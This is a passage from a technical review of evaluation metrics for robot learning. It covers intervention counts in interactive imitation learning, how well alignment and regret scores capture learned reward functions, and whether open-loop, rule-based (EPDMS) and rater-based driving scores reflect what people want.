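The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the one Peng and colleagues state. They assume that the person's error rate is at most ε on average, but the εψ term holds only if the error rate is at most ε during takeovers. People tend to take over in the most difficult situations.

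More importantly, the bound covers only shared control during training. When the policy drives alone, nobody corrects its errors, and the car can drift into states that the supervisor used to keep it out of. In the MetaDrive experiment, HG-DAgger had fewer crashes during training than PVP (56 against about 77), but its policy succeeded in only 4.5% of runs when it drove alone.

Hoque and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a ring over a peg. Policies from an older method, SafeDAgger, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with human help but 24 of 100 without it. Those from its successor, LazyDAgger, succeeded in 11 of 20 with help and 48 of 100 without. An evaluator who looked only at the assisted runs would have chosen SafeDAgger, even though its policies did worse without help.

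### What counts as effort

An intervention count can mean the number of takeovers or the amount of time the person spends in control. In the peg task, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers per successful training run and HG-DAgger needed 1.49. But ThriftyDAgger's takeovers were much longer, so the person performed 43.6 actions per run, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs, and HG-DAgger's in 57. When Hoque and colleagues removed ThriftyDAgger's novelty test, takeovers fell to 0.79 per run and successes fell to 49.

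Cai and colleagues use a third measure, "expert-involved steps", which counts the steps that need the expert's attention. If the expert decides when to intervene, every step counts, because the expert has to watch throughout. If the learner asks for help, only the steps in which the expert acts count. They compared methods at a limit of 2,000 such steps, in MetaDrive and in a MiniGrid task, a gridworld where the learner must open doors and pass through four rooms to reach a goal. They then ran the finished policies 50 times without help.

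| Method | MetaDrive: expert's share of steps | MetaDrive: success rate | MiniGrid: expert's share of steps | MiniGrid: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| PVP | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| AIM | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

(Ensemble-DAgger asks for help when several versions of the policy disagree. The PVP figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Cai and colleagues trained every policy by plain imitation of the expert's actions in order to compare only the rules for intervening.)

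AIM had the highest success rate in both tasks. It also had the lowest intervention rate in MiniGrid, but in MetaDrive, PVP and ThriftyDAgger had lower intervention rates than AIM and much worse policies.

The expert was a neural network, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of human participants as a limitation. The network succeeded in 84% of MetaDrive runs and 78% of MiniGrid runs, so AIM's policy came close to the expert in driving. But the network had learned from a reward function that its designers wrote. The results therefore show how well AIM copies a program, and provide no evidence about whether a person would have approved of the driving.

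The effort measure suits a program better than a person. It leaves out the cost of being interrupted, which Hoque and colleagues include in their definition of the supervisor's burden:

burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + actions per takeover)

Suppose switching takes a person as long as ten actions each time they take over. One takeover of 20 actions then takes as long as 30 actions, while 20 takeovers of one action each take as long as 220. Both count as 20 expert-involved steps, because that measure leaves out switching time. It also leaves out stress and the strain of being on call.

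Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten participants, who supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them least, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under the next best methods. Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. These ratings concern the work of supervising, and the researchers did not ask participants whether the robots did the task as they wanted.

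### When real people step in

Cai and colleagues' simulated expert intervenes whenever the learner's action differs enough from its own. People seem to follow a different rule. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than at other times. The takeovers stood out because progress towards completing the task had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

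The corrections were often poor as well. In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained policy tended to choose different and better actions, such as grasping an object from the other side. So a policy's actions can differ from its supervisor's corrections and still accomplish the task well, at least when only success matters.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated person who usually intervenes when progress stalls. They ranked six learning methods by final success, and the order was the same with this simulated person as with real people. Rankings from simulated people who intervened at random or in response to single bad actions matched the real ranking less closely. Results from a simulated expert like Cai and colleagues' may therefore not apply to human supervisors.

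If people mainly react to stalled progress, a low intervention count shows mostly that the learner keeps moving towards the goal. In the gridworld with two penalty cells, the hasty policy moves steadily from B1 towards the goal, passing through both cells. A supervisor who intervened only when it got stuck would never intervene, even if they wanted the careful route.

Recent studies do collect ratings, but often of the experience of correcting the robot. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes the person's action with the policy's during a takeover instead of giving the person complete control. With data from experienced demonstrators, its finished policies had success rates at least 30 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's on two real-world tasks. Fourteen novices also tried both methods and collected data faster with BlenDAgger, but their ratings of workload and of how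 it felt to give corrections showed no clear difference. They never saw the resulting policies.

The questionnaire in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses intent more directly, with separate questions about whether the robot needed few corrections, whether it did the task the way the person wanted, and whether a correction spoiled parts of the task that were already right. Researchers can therefore check whether robots that need few corrections also do the task the way the person wanted.

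Interpreting a fall in corrections also requires knowing how much people's corrections change when the policy does not. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 120 people corrected a robot arm 3,585 times. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following routes planned in advance. The researchers were studying when people first step in during a run, and this timing varied widely. If a robot in such an experiment repeated the same routes, any fall in corrections would have to come from a change in the people.

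## Do the scores used in reward-learning experiments show how good the behaviour is?

Researchers usually test a method for learning reward functions on simulated people before they try it on real ones. They draw a set of reward weights at random and write a program that answers the learner's questions as a person with those weights would, including mistakes. Then they compare the learner's inferred weights with the original ones, which they could not do with a real person. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) used this approach, and the practice has continued. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) reports a study with 101 real people, but it still scores the learner against a true reward function known to the researchers.

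Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, sorted the scores in use into three families. Weight-based scores measure how close the learned weights w′ are to the true weights w. The most common one is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two:

alignment = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

It equals 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions, whatever their overall size.

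For a reward-based score, the researcher finds the best trajectory under the learned weights and calculates its reward under the true weights. Relative reward divides this by the highest true reward any trajectory could earn (or inverts the ratio if rewards are negative), so 1 is optimal. Regret is the difference between the two rewards.

Predictive scores measure how well the learned reward function predicts a person's choices in comparisons held out of training. They are the only one of the three kinds that doesn't require the true weights.

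### Two estimates, equally close to the truth

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give an example in which a robot drives at constant speed to a goal and can choose how tightly it turns. The reward has two features, the length of the path and its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and both count as costs. The person cares about them equally. Two learners have each got the weights slightly wrong, in opposite directions:

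| Weights for length and jerk | Alignment | Reward, first goal | Relative reward, first goal | Reward, second goal | Relative reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (true) | 1 | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

(The paper prints the last relative reward as .1, which must be a misprint, since it also gives a regret of zero.)

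The two estimates have the same alignment score, although the first loses 0.08 on the way to the first goal and the second loses 0.52. The reward-based scores reflect this difference, but the order reverses at the second goal. A researcher who tested only on the first goal would choose the wrong estimate for the second goal.

### Why good scores guarantee so little

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. Their first theorem is that, for any alignment below 1, there is no limit on how much reward the learner can lose.

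This happens because behaviour changes in jumps as the weights vary. As the weight on path length rises, a robot going round an obstacle keeps to the same side, then switches to the other. Near that switch, a tiny error in the weights can make the learner choose the wrong route. Suppose one route has 100 units of the first feature only, the other has 101 units of the second only, and a lower weighted sum is better. With true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the sums are 50 and 50.5, so the first route is better. A learner with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 gets sums of 51 and 49.49, and takes the second. Its alignment is 0.9998 and its regret is 0.5. If both routes were a thousand times longer, the alignment would be the same and the regret would be 500.

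The learner in this example never loses more than 1% of the best value, so the theorem is less serious than it sounds. When every feature is a cost and every weight is positive, the relative loss is limited by how far off the individual weights are. The estimate of 0.4 and 0.6 has one weight 20% too low and the other 20% too high, so its path can cost at most 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times as much as the best one, whatever the goal.

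Alignment is a poor guide to that limit, though, because errors in small weights hardly affect it. If the true weights are 1 and 0.01 and the estimates are 1 and 0.1, the second weight is ten times too high, yet the alignment is 0.996. Given a choice between 9 units of the first cost and 100 units of the second, a learner using these estimates would choose the 9 units. Under the true weights, that choice has a total cost of 9, while the other has a total cost of 1. Weights this different in size are common, since a reward function may have to combine metres driven with collisions.

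The second theorem shows that however good the relative reward is in a training environment, it can be as low as 0 in some test environments, because the training environment may never involve the weights that matter later. In the gridworld with two penalty cells, if the person wanted the learner to be careful, a hasty learner has a relative reward of 1 when its runs start in column 4 but only 5 / 21 = 0.24 when they start from B1. If each penalty cell subtracted 1,000 points instead of 10, the relative reward from B1 would be 0.0025, while the one from column 4 would still be 1.

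### How often it happens

Wilde and Alonso-Mora used three tasks to see how the scores behave outside worst cases. The first was a path-planning problem like the one above, with closeness to people as a third feature. The second was a driving simulator with four features, and the third was a robot arm serving drinks, with eight. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights, used some as the true weights of simulated people, and treated all 100 as estimates a learner might have reached. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 combinations of person and environment.

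The table gives average correlations. Pearson's coefficient is high when two scores rise together in a straight line, and Spearman's is high when they rank the estimates in the same order.

| Task | Alignment and relative reward: Pearson | Spearman | Reward in training and in testing: Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
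| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On average, alignment was a mediocre predictor of reward in all three tasks, but the relationship varied widely. In driving, the Pearson correlation between alignment and reward was 0.96 for one combination of person and environment and −0.39 for another, where estimates closer to the truth tended to earn less reward. Some environments were so easy that almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 earned close to the maximum reward.

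Reward in training predicted reward in testing well for the serving task and poorly for path planning. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also call the correlations for driving weak, which is fair for the Pearson correlation of 0.48 but hardly for the Spearman correlation of 0.76. In driving, the estimates that did better in training mostly did better in testing, but the size of their advantage in training did not reliably predict its size in testing. This matters less for choosing the better of two methods than for judging whether a particular car is fit to drive.

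### Does the criticism survive a reply?

A defender of the usual scores could point out that worst-case theorems don't show what happens in typical cases, and that the correlation study used estimates that no learner had produced. Two random sets of positive weights have an average alignment of about 0.8, and a learner that has asked twenty sensible questions should do much better, so the correlations mostly describe bad estimates. Wilde and Alonso-Mora concede that their planning problems were simple and that they did not study how often these faults affect published results.

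A later experiment with real learning suggests that the transfer problem is usually mild. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) trained learners on route comparisons from ten simulated people, using a gridworld of brick, gravel, sand and grass. They trained the learners on one map and tested them on three others. Methods that used comparisons only from the training map earned between 4.4% and 6.3% less than the best possible reward on the new maps. Their own method, CRED, also generates maps where the most likely reward functions would lead to different routes, and it earned 0.7% less than the best possible reward when trained with comparisons from those maps as well.

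The standard deviations for the first group were between 13 and 17 percentage points. Since no policy can do better than the best one, a spread that wide around an average loss of about 5% means that most losses were small and a few were very large. Those large losses should worry a user, and the averages don't show them. Inventing environments also didn't always help. In a second task, planning deliveries on real street maps, it raised the loss of one of the simpler methods from 0.6% to 3.5%.

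The other reply, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest themselves, is that researchers can test in many environments instead of one, as is normal elsewhere in machine learning. This works well for typical cases and makes alignment unnecessary, since the researcher measures reward directly, but rare failures are harder to catch. If the environment that exposes a mistake comes up once in a hundred, 50 random tests will miss it 61% of the time. Wilde and Alonso-Mora therefore propose picking test environments adversarially, to find the ones where the learner does worst.

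*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness in how learned reward functions are tested. Researchers often test the policy that trained alongside the reward function. That policy can do well even if the reward function fails to train a new policy from scratch, which would mean the reward function does not capture the intended behaviour. Testing in more environments would not reveal this problem.

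So the reply works against the second theorem for average performance, if the researcher knows the true weights. It is little help to an engineer with a real customer, because the customer would have to judge the behaviour in each of those environments.

### Giving real people a set of weights

One way around this is to tell participants what to want. In Tung, Kumar and colleagues' *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared routes for a delivery robot and for an arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers then correlated the learned reward with the "true" one over a grid of feature values. CRED's median correlation was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for the delivery task, higher than for either of the other methods.

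The researchers had to turn those instructions into numbers, and for the delivery robot they chose −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. A participant who gave less weight to the remark about grass would have followed the instructions just as faithfully but lowered the learner's score. The correlation is also a score based on weights. If the grid covers every combination of feature values, the correlation equals the alignment after rescaling each weight by the range of its feature. This rescaling largely removes the problem with small weights, but the score still does not depend on which route the robot would take.

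Researchers now often report two kinds of score together. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), for example, gives alignment and regret as complementary measures.

### Scores that need no true weights

Biyik and colleagues acknowledged the criticism of alignment and turned to a predictive score, the log-likelihood of comparisons held out from training. They argued that regret did not suit their purpose because they were studying how to learn a reward function, not how to optimise a policy for it.

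A log-likelihood is hard to interpret on its own, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* points out, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for judging whether one is good enough. The score also depends on which comparisons the researcher held out. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) therefore drew the held-out comparisons from the setting where the learner would eventually work. In one simulation, the learner asked about the movements of one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the researchers scored it on the movements of another model. Choosing questions with the second arm in mind gave better scores than choosing them to estimate all the weights precisely.

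Good prediction does not guarantee good behaviour either. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien et al. (2022) found that reward functions learned from comparisons are highly sensitive to spurious features, which correlate with the preferred behaviour but are not the reason for it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed that a reward function with a low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because a policy trained to maximise the learned reward moves away from the situations in the data. They also proved that regret must be low if the expected error on test data is low enough.

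### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance between reward functions that a researcher can compute without training a policy. A small distance from the true reward function predicts low regret, but the true reward function has to be available. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced it with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

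coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their driving example also includes a gamble, a car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes:

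| Option | Reward | Rank by reward | Person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe drive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The remaining pair determines whether the car sets out when one trip in ten ends in a crash. Under this reward function, it would set out at any crash risk below one in six. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so it can be high even when the one disagreement makes the reward function dangerous.

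Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners worked with a 4 × 4 gridworld in which the learner has to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. They saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings.

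The improvement was significant, but the task was easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, learners trained with the worse reward function avoided hunger for fewer than two steps out of 200 on average, while those trained with the better one avoided it for about 30 to 52. There was also no real domain expert, as the researchers had ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger. The study therefore shows that the coefficient can convey a known score to someone choosing a reward function, but it does not show that the coefficient captures what a person wants.

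Twelve trajectories seemed to be enough for this gridworld. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. The researchers chose trajectories of varied quality, and they warn that a set from only one part of the environment may not reveal problems elsewhere. The second theorem of Wilde and Alonso-Mora applies here as much as to reward-based scores.

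### The successor, with a person's judgements

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) went on to use real judgements, all from one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander and chose the better clip in each pair. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match those choices. All of them could see the total reward that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six practitioners' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

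The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). The standard error for the group of five was 0.20, the largest possible for five success rates averaging 0.20, which means that one person's reward function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward function had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

The researchers also trained reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In Lunar Lander this gave a success rate of 70%, against 50% for the usual training method, but the difference could be due to chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7 it produced significantly faster laps, but the preferences for speed came from recorded lap times, not from people. The new method largely ignores comparisons that the reward function gets badly wrong. This is sensible when those comparisons are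 mistakes, but they may also be the only evidence that the reward function is missing a feature. A high coefficient is no longer independent evidence once a learner has trained on it, so the researchers were right to judge the results by landings and driving statistics instead.

Similar scores are becoming more common. *Robometer* (2026) uses Kendall's tau to check whether a reward model for robots ranks failed, mediocre and successful runs in the right order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient itself, but compares learned rewards with the simulator's own reward, which again requires a known answer.

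Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested most directly whether the coefficient predicts good behaviour, in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They had a language model write reward functions for racing, trained a policy on each, and had a second AI model choose the better policy in each pair. Then they checked whether the reward function with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred policy. The coefficient did little better than chance when it was computed from few comparisons, and became reliably better only at around 100. Even this result may overstate its accuracy, because the comparisons used to compute the coefficient were also among the 400 used to test it.

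Ma and colleagues also had some of the same pairs judged by ten people who knew the game. These people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the AI model's choices matched theirs 74.1% of the time. At 78.5% agreement, one person's choices would have a coefficient of about 0.57 when scored against another's, so a reward function that reaches 0.57 on such a task matches a person's choices about as well as a second person would.

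## Does matching recorded driving show that a policy drives as people want?

Human driving is easy to record in bulk, so developers often judge a driving policy by open-loop evaluation, which scores how closely its predictions match what a human driver did. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But to conclude from a low error that people would approve of the driving, developers must assume that the policy also drives well when it controls the car, and that people like driving that scores well. Researchers have tested these two assumptions in separate experiments.

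### Low error and bad driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested the first step in the CARLA simulator. They trained 45 models on recordings of an automated driver that knew the map and the position of every car and pedestrian. The models predicted only the steering angle, and the automated driver supplied the throttle and brake. They then compared each model's steering error with its success rate over 25 trips. Among the half of the models with the smallest errors, the correlation between squared error and success rate was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign) in a town and weather that the models had never seen.

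They also tested whether developers, who often have to choose between versions of a model, could find the best driver by picking the version with the lowest error. The test covered six design decisions, such as the amount of training data or the depth of the network, in each of two towns. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, only slightly better than the 5 or so expected from picking at random, counting ties. In one set of four models, higher squared error went with better driving. Their errors were 0.0007, 0.0010, 0.0013 and 0.0014, and their success rates were 76%, 84%, 88% and 92%, respectively.

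Ranking models by thresholded relative error identified the best driver in 10 of 12 cases. This metric is the share of predictions that miss the recorded steering angle by more than 10% of that angle, so a small error counts as a miss on a straight road but not in a sharp bend. By this standard, even the best models were wrong in about 89% of frames, although one of them completed 96% of its trips in the town it had trained in.

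Prediction error is a poor guide because it is averaged over the whole recording, while a crash may depend on half a second. Suppose a ten-minute recording, at ten frames a second, contains one sharp corner where the driver steers at 0.5 for five frames, on a scale from −1 to 1. One policy is off by 0.02 in every frame, alternately to the left and to the right. Another copies the driver perfectly, except that it goes straight on at the corner. The second policy has the lower average error, even though it misses the corner.

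| Measure | Policy that wobbles | Policy that misses the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Thresholded relative error | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The policy that leaves the road scores better on all three measures. In open-loop evaluation, its mistake has no consequences, because the next frame still shows the view from the human driver's position. In closed-loop evaluation, the mistake puts the car on the verge, and the car may drift further into states that the recordings don't cover.

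Codevilla and colleagues found two models with similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. On a graph of the steering, the only obvious difference was a brief, large error in a turn.

Changing the recordings strengthened the correlation between error and driving success more than changing the error formula did. When the researchers disturbed the automated driver's steering, so that the recordings showed it recovering, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding views from two side cameras, which show roughly what the car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, raised it to 0.77. No alternative formula exceeded 0.65 on the ordinary recordings. Weighting errors by speed was no better than using plain absolute error. Neither was adding errors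 up over successive steps, even though a steady pull to one side is more dangerous than a wobble.

### A weaker relation in harder traffic

Codevilla and colleagues' cars only had to steer, but newer policies do much more. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models that also controlled speed. The models differed in their networks, training length, sensors and how much of the network the researchers randomly switched off during the test. The models drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The main closed-loop measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences, then averages over routes.

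| Open-loop measure | Correlation with success rate (2018) | Correlation with driving score (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Absolute steering error | 0.61 | – |
| Quantised classification error | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | – | 0.69 |

(Quantised classification error sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts how often the policy picks the wrong one.)

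The two columns use different closed-loop measures, so the size of the fall in correlation is uncertain. The fall could be larger in a like-for-like comparison, because Codevilla and colleagues dropped their worst models, which usually lowers a correlation, while Aich and colleagues kept all of theirs.

Their own measure gives more weight to frames where the model is unsure. They run the network several times on the same frame, each time with random parts switched off, and calculate the variance u of its predictions. Then

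uncertainty-weighted error = Σₜ βₜ · average over frames of (u^γ · errorₜ)

where t runs over ordinary error measures such as squared and absolute error, β sets how much each one counts, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty matters. In the invented example, suppose u^γ is 100 in the five frames at the corner and 1 everywhere else. The squared error of the policy that misses the corner rises to 0.021, while that of the wobbling policy stays at 0.0004, so the order is now right. If the network is confidently wrong about the corner, however, the weighting doesn't help.

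A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained, and it may be an overestimate. Aich and colleagues describe the β weights as optimised but do not say on which data. If they tuned them on the same 82 models, the correlation would be lower on new ones. Some of the models were also deliberately impaired, and telling an impaired network from an intact one is easier than choosing between two good ones.

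When the researchers took the uncertainty from one fixed model instead of from each model being tested, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which fixed model they used. This suggests that the measure works mainly by identifying difficult frames, regardless of which network's uncertainty is used. Measuring uncertainty as the disagreement between several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80.

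They also tested uncertainty-weighted error on small remote-controlled vehicles. Indoors, with traffic lights and toy robots and dinosaurs crossing the road, it had the highest correlation with every closed-loop measure. On a longer outdoor route among pedestrians, it was the best predictor of success, but plain action error predicted the driving score better.

### One driver's path as the right answer

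Many newer policies predict a path instead of a steering angle. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted positions and the recorded ones, and final displacement error is the distance between the last predicted position and the corresponding recorded one. Both treat the recorded path as the only correct one.

Suppose a driver passes a fallen box with 2 metres to spare on the left. A policy that passes it equally safely on the right is 4 metres from the recorded path, while one that drives straight into the box is only 2 metres from it. On nuScenes, a popular dataset, a policy can also score well without using any view of the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies got strong results there by simply extending the car's past motion.

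Closed-loop scores avoid this problem because they measure what happens to the car, but they do not agree very well with one another. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, the average share of a trip completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between offences. Someone who cares most about finishing the trip might therefore choose a different policy from someone who cares most about obeying the rules, and no single score could match both preferences.

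Direct evidence on whether people approve of whole drives is scarce. The MetaDrive study, in which performance ratings and success rates ranked four methods in the same order, had only five participants. Most of the larger comparisons use planned trajectories of a few seconds. They test the kinds of rules used in closed-loop scores, but not how people feel after a journey.

### Scoring by rules

NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, scores such short plans. It takes a real recorded scene, moves the car along the policy's planned trajectory for about four seconds, and checks what would have happened. Other road users keep to their recorded movements and do not react, so the test falls between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. Its original score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), combines collisions, progress and comfort. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give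 the formula for the extended version, EPDMS:

EPDMS = (product of the penalty scores) × (weighted average of the quality scores)

The penalty scores cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. Each is 1 if the car complies and 0 for a serious violation, so one serious violation makes the whole score 0. The quality scores cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. Lane keeping drops from 1 to 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Progress is the distance the car covered divided by the distance a standard planning program would have covered, capped at 1.

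Suppose a van has stopped in the lane. One car moves over and passes it, and another waits behind it, covering 30% of the standard distance. If the five quality scores had equal weights (the real ones differ) and everything else were perfect, the scores would be:

| | Lane keeping | Progress | Other three | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the van | 0 | 1 | 1 each | 0.80 |
| Waits behind it | 1 | 0.3 | 1 each | 0.86 |

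Most passengers would want to pass the van. Song and colleagues calculated EPDMS for the trained human drivers in the recordings, who often make this kind of manoeuvre. The drivers averaged only 0.90 on the test scenes, losing marks mainly for lane keeping and progress and almost none for safety. In *NTR*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 0.909 for a learned policy on the same scenes. If both teams computed the score in the same way, that policy has slightly outscored the people it learned from, and a further gain would not necessarily bring it closer to what people want.

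### Scoring by rated examples

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, took a different approach with its Rater Feedback Score. Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 short recordings of unusual situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. They argue that fixed rules work badly in these situations because time to collision is hard to define for a flock of birds and a car may be right to leave the road in an emergency.

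For each situation, trained raters chose three different five-second trajectories from a computer-generated set and scored each from 0 to 10. At least one of the three had to be good. Raters started at 10 and took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, with further deductions if several faults occurred together.

A policy's trajectory gets the rating of a nearby example, reduced if it is too far away:

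score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance from the example divided by the permitted distance. This is calculated both along the road and across it, and the larger result is used. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the permitted distances after five seconds are 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres across it. Both are halved at walking pace.

Suppose the policy's trajectory is 1.2 times the permitted distance from an example rated 8. Its score is 8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5.0. For a fast car that is too far to one side, just 36 extra centimetres lower the score by about three points. At 1.3 times the permitted distance, the score is about 4.

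The policy gets its best score against any of the three examples, averaged over two moments, three and five seconds ahead. Any result below 4 is raised to 4. A policy therefore gets a 4 if it turns right where all the examples turn left, if it exactly follows an example that raters gave a 2, or if it takes a sensible trajectory that resembles none of the examples. The score separates good driving from the rest, but it can't distinguish odd driving from dangerous driving.

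The Rater Feedback Score and displacement error often rank systems differently. Xu and colleagues found that the two were only mildly related among 19 entries to Waymo's public competition. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, but its rater score was well below most of the others. HMVLM had a larger displacement error than many entries, but its rater score was near the top (7.74, where the highest they discuss is 7.99).

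Rater scores and displacement error can also improve together. When Li and colleagues (NTR) added an extra training task to an existing policy, its rater score rose from 7.71 to 8.00 and its average displacement error over five seconds fell by 10%. Better vision probably helps a car both choose a sensible manoeuvre and follow the recorded one.

However, the raters judged trajectories other than the policies' own, and the formula assumes that their ratings also apply to any trajectory close by. To validate the score, Xu and colleagues gave a policy features that should improve its driving, such as more cameras, and confirmed that the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They do not report asking raters to score the policy's own trajectories, which would have been a more direct test.

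### How often rules and people disagree

To compare EPDMS with human choices, Song and colleagues looked for scenes where they expected EPDMS to be wrong and paired the human driver's trajectory with an alternative from a fixed library. One of the researchers then chose the better trajectory in each of 1,166 test pairs.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Human driver's trajectory preferred |
|---|---|---|
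| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (92%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60%) |
| All | 1,166 | 912 (78%) |

EPDMS matched the researcher's judgement in 41.4% of the pairs, which is below chance. The way the pairs were selected almost guaranteed a poor result, so this figure doesn't show that EPDMS is wrong more than half the time in ordinary traffic. In the progress-only pairs, for example, the library trajectory always went further and was otherwise perfect, so EPDMS necessarily scored it higher. The experiment does show that the disagreements are systematic. People accept a brief departure from the lane to get past an obstacle, and they often accept slow driving when there is a reason for it.

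Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could in principle recognise such reasons. Without special training, GPT-5 matched the researcher's choice in 55.2% of pairs and OpenAI's o3 in 53.3%, not much better than chance. Song and colleagues trained a smaller model for the task, also called DriveCritic, which reached 76.0%. When they swapped the order of the two trajectories, its choice changed in 18% of pairs.

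Always choosing the human driver's trajectory would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than DriveCritic. DriveCritic's input did not identify the human's trajectory, but that trajectory was the correct answer in every training pair that traded lane keeping against progress, so DriveCritic may partly have learned to recognise human-looking paths. There was only one annotator, and nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed.

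### Choosing which rules apply

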